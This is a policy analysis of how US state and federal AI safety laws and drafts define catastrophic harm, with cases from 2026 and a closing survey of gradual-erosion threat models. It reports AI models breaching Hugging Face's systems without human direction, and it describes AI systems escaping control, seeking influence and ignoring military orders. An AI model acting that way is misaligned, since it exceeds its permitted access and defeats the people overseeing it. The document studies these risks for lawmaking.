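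The July 2025 version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people but was otherwise broader than the law California enacted. It counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not a person directed it. By September, legislators had lowered the threshold to 50 people and removed the references to a scheme or course of conduct and to assisting in cyberattacks.

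Lawmakers made many of these changes to win over opponents. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists narrower definitions, the new exclusions and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Halving the casualty threshold made the law stricter, while the other changes to the definition made it more lenient. For cyberattacks, the lenient changes probably matter more, since people direct most attacks and an attack is much more likely to cost $1 billion than to kill 51 people.

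New York followed a similar course. Its RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and had no single-incident rule. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and a March 2026 amendment replaced the definition and most of the duties with California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that did not become the state's frontier law, also set its threshold at 100 people. A threshold of 50 became standard only after California adopted it.

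Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The main difference is that Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, provided for annual reports in which state officials could recommend any change to the act, which would include changes to the harm threshold.

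In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, put that requirement back.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act differs from California's in other ways. It adds "cyber" weapons to the weapons pathway and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". A model could therefore fall within the federal definition if it gave someone such assistance in building a destructive computer virus, even if that person supervised every step. A developer would also have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was injured.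 The bill lets an official raise, but not lower, the computing and revenue thresholds that determine whom it covers, and it has no procedure for revising the harm threshold.

| Measure | Stage | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Main use of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | June 2024 version; vetoed that September | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, for some pathways | Barring release of dangerous models |
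| SB 53, California | July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Publishing plans and reporting incidents |
| SB 53, California | Enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publishing plans and reporting incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Safety plans and barring release of dangerous models |
| RAISE Act, New York | Amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publishing plans and reporting incidents |
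| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publishing plans, reporting incidents and annual audits |
| FRONTIER Act, U.S. House | Introduced July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | All of these, and suspending models by order |
| AEGIS, Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Evaluations, reports and suspending models through a court |

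Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models. According to the National Law Review, it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of systems "capable of catastrophic harm". Officials could establish that capability by testing a system, without having to show that anybody was about to use it.

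In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune have worked on their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw it as the only viable AI safety bill before 2027. By October, The News International described it as drafted. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed another bill, whose list of harms includes harms to civil liberties.

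### The same threshold for publishing plans and halting models

A threshold can work well enough for publishing plans but fail as a condition for halting a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can break into hospital computer systems without supervision, and estimates that an attack would kill about 20 people. California's law would probably still require the developer to describe its tests for unsupervised cyberattacks, because the same tests cover attacks that would kill 20 people or 200. No one would have to prove the number of deaths for that requirement to apply.

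A government that wants to halt a model must show that it risks causing more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, even when the evidence may support only a guess between five and 500 casualties. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to ten would hardly change what developers publish, but it could decide whether such a model stays in use.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A company that writes a needless paragraph about a risk loses a few days of staff time. If the government halts a safe model, millions of people may lose a tool they depend on, and an administration could halt a model to punish a company it disliked. Failing to halt a dangerous model could be worse still. These are good reasons to control the government's power to halt models carefully, but a high harm threshold is a poor way to do it, because it protects a developer whose model would kill 20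 people as much as one whose model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act relies partly on other controls. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would reduce the harm from a mistaken order without requiring anyone to predict a death toll precisely.

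The House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the deaths themselves need not be close. A model that could already help someone make a biological weapon arguably meets this test even if an attack is a year away. If a court instead required the attack itself to be close, the power would be of little use against weapons that take months to build.

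### The dispute of October 2026

This difference was central to an argument over AEGIS, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under the draft, an imminent risk above California's thresholds would justify blocking a model only if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.

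Most of the critics objected more to what the government would have to prove than to the numbers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

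The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would protect the public less than existing law does. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made much the same complaint, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, argued that the draft was weaker than the policy framework Anthropic had published in June. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these responses in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and accused Anthropic of protecting its business at the expense of safety.

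In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic AI risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The critics argued that the draft was not rigorous enough to justify the power it took away from the states.

Mother Jones objected that, under the draft's threshold, the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which many of the draft's critics preferred. Mother Jones also objected that the draft's list of risks left out fraud using AI. California's law is broader on this point, because it counts theft by false pretense if a model commits it without supervision.

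Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, was more sympathetic. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing a bill, but thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Bullock warned that unless evaluators were licensed, they would compete to offer developers the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Bullock also saw a reason to limit the power to halt models, since a president who disliked a company could abuse it. Anthropic had already been subject to a similar power. The News International reported that US export controls had cut off access to two Anthropic models on June 12, and that the government had lifted the restrictions on June 30.

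Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted. He said the draft was a set of ideas for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. In his view, courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a meaningful legal standard. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said the company would rewrite the language on state laws and was considering stricter rules on incident reports and evaluators.

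Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law. They did not shield companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. But Cimino said it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

Cimino was right about where the numbers came from, but California never made them a condition for halting a model, and the draft shortened the list of pathways. The claim about the government's other tools is also hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model, unless that ban was not meant to cover export controls.

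Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, but that there were now real incidents to test them against. Mowshowitz also thought the government should be able to suspend a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI could not be undone. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than Anthropic's draft, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order before any hearing.

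By November no developer had disclosed an incident above the threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) found that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently reported caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This could mean the threshold is rightly reserved for extreme events, or that it is too high to include any of the warnings so far.

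### Three cases from 2026

Mowshowitz was thinking of the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI models broke into its systems without the human direction typical of an ordinary cyberattack. Based on the general facts, the breach fits California's pathway for unsupervised cyberattacks and perhaps the one for evading control, but it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

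Mowshowitz argued that the breach would therefore not have triggered the thresholds, although any reasonable person would agree that it should have been reported. He is probably right about the thresholds in California's law, since nobody was hurt, unless the models also deceived OpenAI in a way the law covers. He is wrong about the FRONTIER Act and about Anthropic's draft, which Cimino noted would require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

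The breach caused little damage, but the same models could still pose a catastrophic risk if it showed that they could cause $1 billion in damage on another occasion. Whether they could is a technical question on which experts may disagree, and the answer would matter far more for a suspension order than for a report. Although the damage was below the threshold, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported plans for a closed-door session for lawmakers, with speakers including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the breach.

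Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, more than six times the threshold. California counts intangible property, which includes cryptocurrency. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that the FBI held North Korean hackers responsible. Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

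The extent of the AI's contribution is in dispute. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool's contribution was probably material if it gave the hackers access they could not otherwise have gained, but may not have been if they could have stolen the money without it. The law would also apply only if the tool ran on a frontier model.

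A material contribution by Binance's tool might still not be enough, because people apparently planned and directed the theft, which would take it outside California's pathway for unsupervised crime. Binance arguably lost control of its tool, but the hackers took that control, and the word "evading" suggests something the model does itself. A loss of $6.3 billion could therefore fall outside California's definition, whatever the threshold. Assistance with a cyberattack would have been enough under the July 2025 version of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act might also cover the theft, if the tool gave the hackers unpublished help with a cyber weapon.

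The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, tests the exclusion for lawful federal activity. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February. The American military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

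Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but nobody has established publicly that the model contributed to this strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

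The number of deaths is more than twice California's threshold, and they came from a single incident. The first obstacle is that the strike must also fit one of the law's pathways. If a person approved the target, the strike had human oversight, unless the approval was too hurried to be "meaningful". A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many officers may have worked at once and chosen targets beforehand. The conduct would also have to amount to murder if a person had committed it, and a strike based on a mistake about a building normally would not.

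If the strike did fit a pathway, the exclusion would depend on whether the strike was lawful. Under the law of war, a mistaken strike can be lawful, but it may not be if commanders failed to take feasible precautions. To know whether it had to report the deaths to California, a developer would have to judge the legality of its own government's military operation, probably without access to the classified evidence. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The exclusion does not extend to foreign governments or to the states, so if an allied air force or a state police force killed as many people using the same model, the harm would not be excluded even if the operation was lawful.

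## Counting deaths, injuries and property damage

In the Minab and Binance cases, the number of deaths and the sum of money are the facts people dispute least. But even a simple count depends on choices that drafters made beforehand. They had to decide how much damage should count as much as a death, whether a serious injury should count the same as a death, which losses count as property losses, and which harms belong to the same incident.

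### The implied price of a death

Dividing California's $1 billion damage threshold by its casualty threshold of 50 people gives $20 million per person. The act never mentions that figure, and the legislature may have chosen the thresholds because they are round numbers, but setting both still treats a number of casualties as equivalent to an amount of damage.

American agencies have an explicit rate to compare it with, called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. The value does not measure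 what the economy loses when someone dies. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* estimates economic losses from road crashes, but it warns against using these estimates to value safety measures because they leave out people's wish to go on living.

At the department's rate, 50 deaths are worth $710 million, and about 70 are worth $1 billion. California therefore weighs deaths about 40% more heavily against property than the department does. The July 2025 version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 people, which implied a value of $10 million per person. Lowering the threshold to 50 raised the implied value to $20 million.

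The same division gives very different prices for the other thresholds described earlier.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied price of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey on AI risks, 2026 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| China, "particularly serious" accident | 30 | 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | About $470,000 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, lower limit | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
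| UK government, "catastrophic" | 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | At least £10 million (about $13 million) |
| California, SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

The survey's definition implies a value of $100,000 per death, 1/200 of the value implied by California's. This was probably unintended, but it affects what the survey's results mean. A $100 billion loss is far more likely than a million deaths, so an expert who gave a high chance of "catastrophic harm" may have been thinking mostly about money.

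California's two thresholds are also alternatives, and the act has no rule for combining them. Suppose one incident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property, while another kills 51 people and damages nothing. At the department's rate, the first causes nearly $1.5 billion of harm, about twice as much as the second, yet only the second meets a threshold. Lawmakers could combine the two kinds of harm by converting deaths into dollars, but they would then have to set a dollar value for a life in the statute.

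Some federal agencies have been moving away from such prices. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone would prevent, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). It had previously used roughly $11.7 million per life. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the EPA thought its old method conveyed more certainty than the evidence allowed. Critics replied that the agency now valued a life at nothing. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped valuing a child's life at twice an adult's and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A law that counts people, as California's does, avoids these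 disputes because each child or adult counts as one.

Inflation reduces the real value of the $1 billion and also shifts the balance between the two thresholds. The Transportation Department adjusts its figure for prices and incomes, and the figure has risen by about 3.5% a year from $9.1 million in 2012. California's $20 million stays fixed until the legislature amends the act. If the department's figure keeps growing at that pace, it will pass $20 million in about 2035. California would then weigh property more heavily against deaths than the department does, whereas today it gives property less weight.

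### Serious injuries

Under SB 53, a serious injury counts as much as a death. Road safety officials use a finer scale. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, values a "serious" injury at 0.105 of a statistical life, a "severe" one at 0.266 and a "critical" one at 0.593.

On that scale, 51 serious injuries equal a little over five deaths, or about $76 million. If a model escaped its developer's control and released a gas that seriously injured 51 people, all of whom recovered, the incident would exceed California's threshold. If the gas killed 45 people and injured nobody else, the incident would fall below the threshold, although the harm would be about eight times as great.

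Counting deaths and injuries alike can reasonably be defended, because in the first days after an accident nobody knows which of the injured will die, and a company that has to report within 15 days shouldn't have to wait to find out. The defence is weaker if the same count determines whether a government may halt a model.

The act doesn't define "serious injury" either, and the FMCSA's scale is only one way to interpret the term. It's unclear, for example, whether a psychotic breakdown that puts someone in hospital would count. Whether it does could matter a great deal for chatbots, since users who suffer breakdowns may well outnumber those who die.

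One alternative is to give injuries their own threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the advocacy group's model bill for state legislatures, sets the thresholds at 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses. This counts an injury as a fifth of a death, a weight between those for "serious" and "severe" injuries on the road safety scale. But the bill doesn't add the two together, so 99 deaths and 499 injuries would cross neither threshold. It also specifies "physical" injury, which leaves less room to count a mental breakdown, though a breakdown might still count as an "illness".

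### Property damage, financial loss and lost output

People often give the cost of a disaster as a single sum, but that sum can measure different things. Property damage is harm to something that already exists, such as a building. Financial loss is money that a person or company no longer has. Lost output is what the economy would have produced without the disaster.

A long power cut can cause far more lost output than property damage. Suppose a model evades its developer's control and disables a regional grid for ten days. Spoiled food, burst pipes and ruined industrial equipment cost $400 million, while closed factories, shops and offices fail to produce $6 billion of goods and services. California counts "damage to, or loss of, property", so the $400 million qualifies. The $6 billion probably doesn't, because a court would be unlikely to treat income not yet earned as property. The power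 cut would therefore probably fall short of the threshold unless more than 50 people died or were seriously injured.

A theft of $1.1 billion from a bank would cross the act's property damage threshold, even though economic output would not fall and the thief would gain what the customers lost. This is because the act defines property as "tangible or intangible". A bank balance is a legal claim on the bank, and patents, trade secrets and cryptocurrency have no physical form either. If the act covered only physical objects, its provision on unsupervised theft would exclude most of what a model could steal.

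The text that AGORA reproduces gives no reason for excluding falls in share values, but two reasons are plausible. Share prices respond to rumours and moods as well as to real damage. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, puts the company's valuation at more than $850 billion. A disappointing product could easily cause a fall of 0.12%, which would be more than $1 billion. Counting share values could also count the same loss twice, because a factory fire destroys property and also lowers the value of the company that owns it.

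Because of this exclusion, a market crash would count for very little. If a model escaped control and set off selling that wiped $2 trillion from share prices, none of that sum would count, even if pension funds had to cut payments. The act doesn't exclude bonds by name, but it is doubtful whether a bond that has only fallen in price has suffered "damage". Stolen shares presumably do count, since the owner has lost the shares themselves.

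Other drafts treat these cases differently. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" without a dollar threshold, so the ten-day power cut would qualify whatever it cost. The definitions in Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft from June, include intangible property and do not exclude share values. A crash would be more likely to count under that draft, but only if the model caused it through one of the draft's pathways, which closely resemble California's.

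### Indirect deaths

A ten-day power cut would also kill people indirectly, through closed dialysis clinics, heat, or fumes from generators running indoors. California's wording is probably broad enough to include these deaths, since it covers harm that arises from the incident and to which a model "materially" contributes. But the deaths would be hard to identify, because a death certificate may list only heart failure.

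Researchers can estimate a disaster's death toll from excess mortality, the number of deaths in a period minus the number expected without the event. The result can be far higher than the official count. Puerto Rico's government put the death toll from Hurricane Maria in 2017 at 64 for months, until researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over six months and the government adopted their figure.

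Comparing total deaths with the expected number can reveal thousands of extra deaths, but not 51. About 5,500 people die in California in an ordinary week. Even if that number varied only by chance, it would differ from the average by more than 50 in about half of all weeks. A developer whose model caused a power cut might never learn from these statistics whether the outage had killed more than 50 people, and a prosecutor could not use them to prove that it had.

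Excess mortality is even less useful for counting deaths connected with chatbots, because there is no single event after which deaths can be compared with the weeks before. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users showed clear signs of suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* relays calculations that this amounts to more than 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users. Most would presumably have had such thoughts anyway. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at roughly the world's average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 80,000 of them would do so every year without any influence from the chatbot, and another 60 deaths would not be noticeable in that total.

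The total could also hide deaths that a chatbot contributed to, because the chatbot may talk other people out of suicide. Excess mortality measures the net effect. California's law counts only the deaths to which a model contributed, so a developer would have to count each of them even if its product saved more people than it harmed.

### What the single-incident rule excludes

SB 53 counts deaths toward its threshold for catastrophic risk only if they result from a single incident. A model that killed 51 people in one incident would meet the threshold, but about 520 deaths over ten years, one each week in separate incidents, would not.

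Drafters have practical reasons to want a single-incident rule. A reporting deadline needs a starting point, and a single incident provides one. If deaths were added up over a year, the deadline would presumably run from the 51st death, and the developer would have to keep a running count of deaths that it might learn about only when a family sued.

The rule also prevents a product from becoming "catastrophic" merely because it is popular. Whether a product reaches a fixed number of deaths in a year depends on how many people use it as well as how dangerous it is. A chatbot with 900 million users that contributed to one death a year for every 15 million users would contribute to 60 deaths a year, though many ordinary products may be more dangerous than that.

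The meaning of "a single incident" is less clear when one flaw causes thousands of separate harms. For example, a faulty update might lead 5,000 copies of a model, each doing the accounts of a different firm, to move clients' money where nobody can recover it. If each firm loses $400,000, the total reaches $2 billion within a week. On a narrow reading, these are 5,000 incidents, none of them close to the threshold, but on a broad reading they are one incident with 5,000 victims.

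The wording slightly favours the narrow reading. The incident must involve "a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and the developer, not the model, released the update. Legislators also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" before they passed the bill, so a court could infer that they knew how to cover a series of connected harms and chose not to. But the act instructs courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and a $2 billion loss within a week from one flaw looks like something the legislature wanted to hear about.

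Insurance law has had the same problem for decades, because many policies set a limit for each "occurrence". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the contract. The meaning of "occurrence" had not been settled in advance even with billions of dollars at stake, so a company's lawyers cannot be sure what "incident" means either. California could remove much of the doubt by stating whether harms with a common technical cause count together.

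### Deaths that plaintiffs have linked to ChatGPT

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what accumulated harm from a chatbot might look like. The complaint describes a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six, and alleges that ChatGPT explained to the gunman how to operate the weapon. It also alleges that the man accused of killing two graduate students in 2026 used the chatbot to plan the crime. The complaint cites two more deaths: a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine a herbal supplement with an anti-anxiety drug, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot.

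In total, six people died, in different places and through separate conversations. The largest single event killed two people. Under the single-incident rule, such cases would not count as a catastrophe, however many there were.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they accuse it of misleading consumers about safety and creating a public nuisance, and no court has yet established the allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported that the complaints refer to separate wrongful-death cases brought by families, and that an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to protections the company has introduced for younger users. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists the suits and notes that in the Raine case OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT.

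Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths caused by chatbots. By November 2025, journalists and plaintiffs had publicly tied nine deaths to ChatGPT, according to Dupré's *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*. The true number could be much higher, because most families never read a dead relative's conversations. It could also be lower, because a person who confided in a chatbot before dying might have died anyway. CSET's test, whether the harm would have happened without the AI, is very hard to apply to a suicide.

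The public nuisance claim uses an old legal way of adding up scattered harm. A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. The state can therefore ask a court to consider ChatGPT's effect on its residents as a whole, without showing that any one event was large. Florida wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, and the claim doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. Accumulated harm can therefore still be addressed in court, even though California's rule excludes it from the special system of plans and reports for catastrophic risk. That system is designed to work before people die, whereas these suits came after deaths had occurred.

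### Two ways to drop the rule

The Great American AI Act draft kept California's thresholds for harm "as a result of a frontier model" doing one of the listed things, but it had no single-incident rule, no time limit and no rule about which harms to group together. Read literally, the draft could count deaths spread over five or even twenty years. It's also unclear whether a developer's count would return to zero when the developer replaced a model with a new one.

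The draft suited accumulated harm better than California's law in one respect, because outside auditors would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An auditor could have weighed any suicides a chatbot prevented against those it contributed to.

The Future of Life Institute's bill specifies how to add up harm. Deaths and injuries count if they come from one event or from the "cumulative operation" of a single developer's models over any twelve months. The bill also counts property damage over twelve months. A model must have caused the harm, but the bill doesn't list the ways it must do so, so the harm need not involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control.

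The bill uses the definition for a different purpose, to make developers pay for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. A yearly total is more workable for liability than for reporting, since a court can count the deaths afterwards. But it also has the strange result that the families of 99 people would have no claim under the bill until a 100th person died in the same twelve months, and then all of them might.

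### One year of harm under three rules

Suppose that in one year 60 people die by suicide after separate conversations with one company's frontier model, and everyone accepts that the model caused the deaths. In the same year, the model carries out frauds that cost 200,000 people an average of $15,000 each, or $3 billion in all.

| Harm over the year | California, SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | Future of Life Institute's bill |
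|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths after separate conversations | No | Probably not | No |
| $3 billion in frauds, with the model acting alone | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| $3 billion in frauds, with people directing the model | No | No | Unclear |

Probably none of the three would cover the 60 deaths. In California, they would count as 60 separate incidents. The federal draft could add them together, but they fit its pathways poorly, because encouraging a suicide is usually a separate crime from murder and the model did not clearly evade anyone's control. The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't have these obstacles, but it requires 100 deaths. If there were 100, it would be the only one of the three that clearly applied.

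California's list includes theft by false pretense if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the main obstacle to counting the frauds is the single-incident rule. A prosecutor could argue that all the frauds were one incident, but would have to explain why the legislature removed the word "scheme". Under the federal draft, the losses could be added together, and the $3 billion total is three times the threshold. But if criminals supervised the model closely, both definitions would exclude the frauds regardless of the total.

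The Future of Life Institute's bill sets no condition about who directed the model, but it may not cover money lost to fraud. It counts "damage to property", while California and the federal draft count damage to or loss of property. Money sent to a fraudster is lost but not damaged. A court might read the phrase broadly enough to include such losses, given the bill's purpose, or might decide that the drafters meant things like buildings and machines. Adding "or loss of" would remove the ambiguity.

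Both totals in this example built up gradually over a year. Proving that the model caused them could be hard, but the harm is as concrete as any that California counts. Since gradual harm like this can be measured, lawmakers who exclude it would need another reason, such as the burden of keeping count or the view that consumer protection law already deals with it.

A definition without the single-incident rule would still leave out the decline of a country's courts, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A legislature could add up deaths and fraud losses over a year without taking a position on courts, elections or the press.

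## How AI could erode institutions gradually

To include the slow decline of a country's courts or press in a definition of catastrophic harm, a legislature would first need an account of how AI could cause it. Researchers have offered several since 2019. In most, nobody intends to damage an institution, and each AI system may do roughly what its owner asked. These accounts mainly concern humanity as a whole, and some end in extinction, but the same processes could occur within one country without going nearly that far.

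### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning, the method behind modern AI, helps people pursue goals that are easy to measure more than goals that are not. For example, a system can learn by trial and error to persuade people to vote for a candidate, because someone can quickly check whether it worked, but it can't learn this way to help them decide whether the candidate would be good for the country.

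Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the force catches more burglars. Later, the easiest way to lower the figure may be to discourage people from reporting crimes or to make residents feel safe when they are not. Officials can correct the measure once they notice, and Christiano expected that they would for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections without AI, which again optimizes for something easy to measure.

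People would really be getting richer during much of this erosion, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that something was. There would also be no specific incident from which to count a reporting deadline.

The second half of the essay makes a stronger assumption, that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while this helps them get it. A war or a cyberattack could then cause many automated systems to fail at once, with obvious destruction. Christiano also described a version without obvious destruction, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The weaker assumption in the first half of the essay is enough to explain how a country's courts or press could decline.

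### Pressures behind the last mistake

People often sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system failing. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and competition around a technology. For example, some historians think railways helped cause the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

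CSET traced the death in the 2018 Uber crash to the car's AI model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might close the project. Both accounts can be right, but they support different remedies, improving the model in the first case and changing the pressure on the engineers in the second.

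Laws that list causal pathways, such as California's, mostly cover the last step, which is what a model did in a particular incident. But if every newspaper in a country replaces reporters with AI because its rivals have, no single model or editor makes much difference, and an editor who refuses may go out of business.

It would be hard to base a legal duty on structural causes, since nearly every accident is caused partly by the incentives around it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category limited to risks where such causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. The structural perspective is more useful for tracing the causes of a harm than for deciding who must report it.

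### Small harms that weaken resilience

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until it collapses after a triggering event that it could otherwise have survived.

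Kasirzadeh illustrated the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't organise a joint response because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

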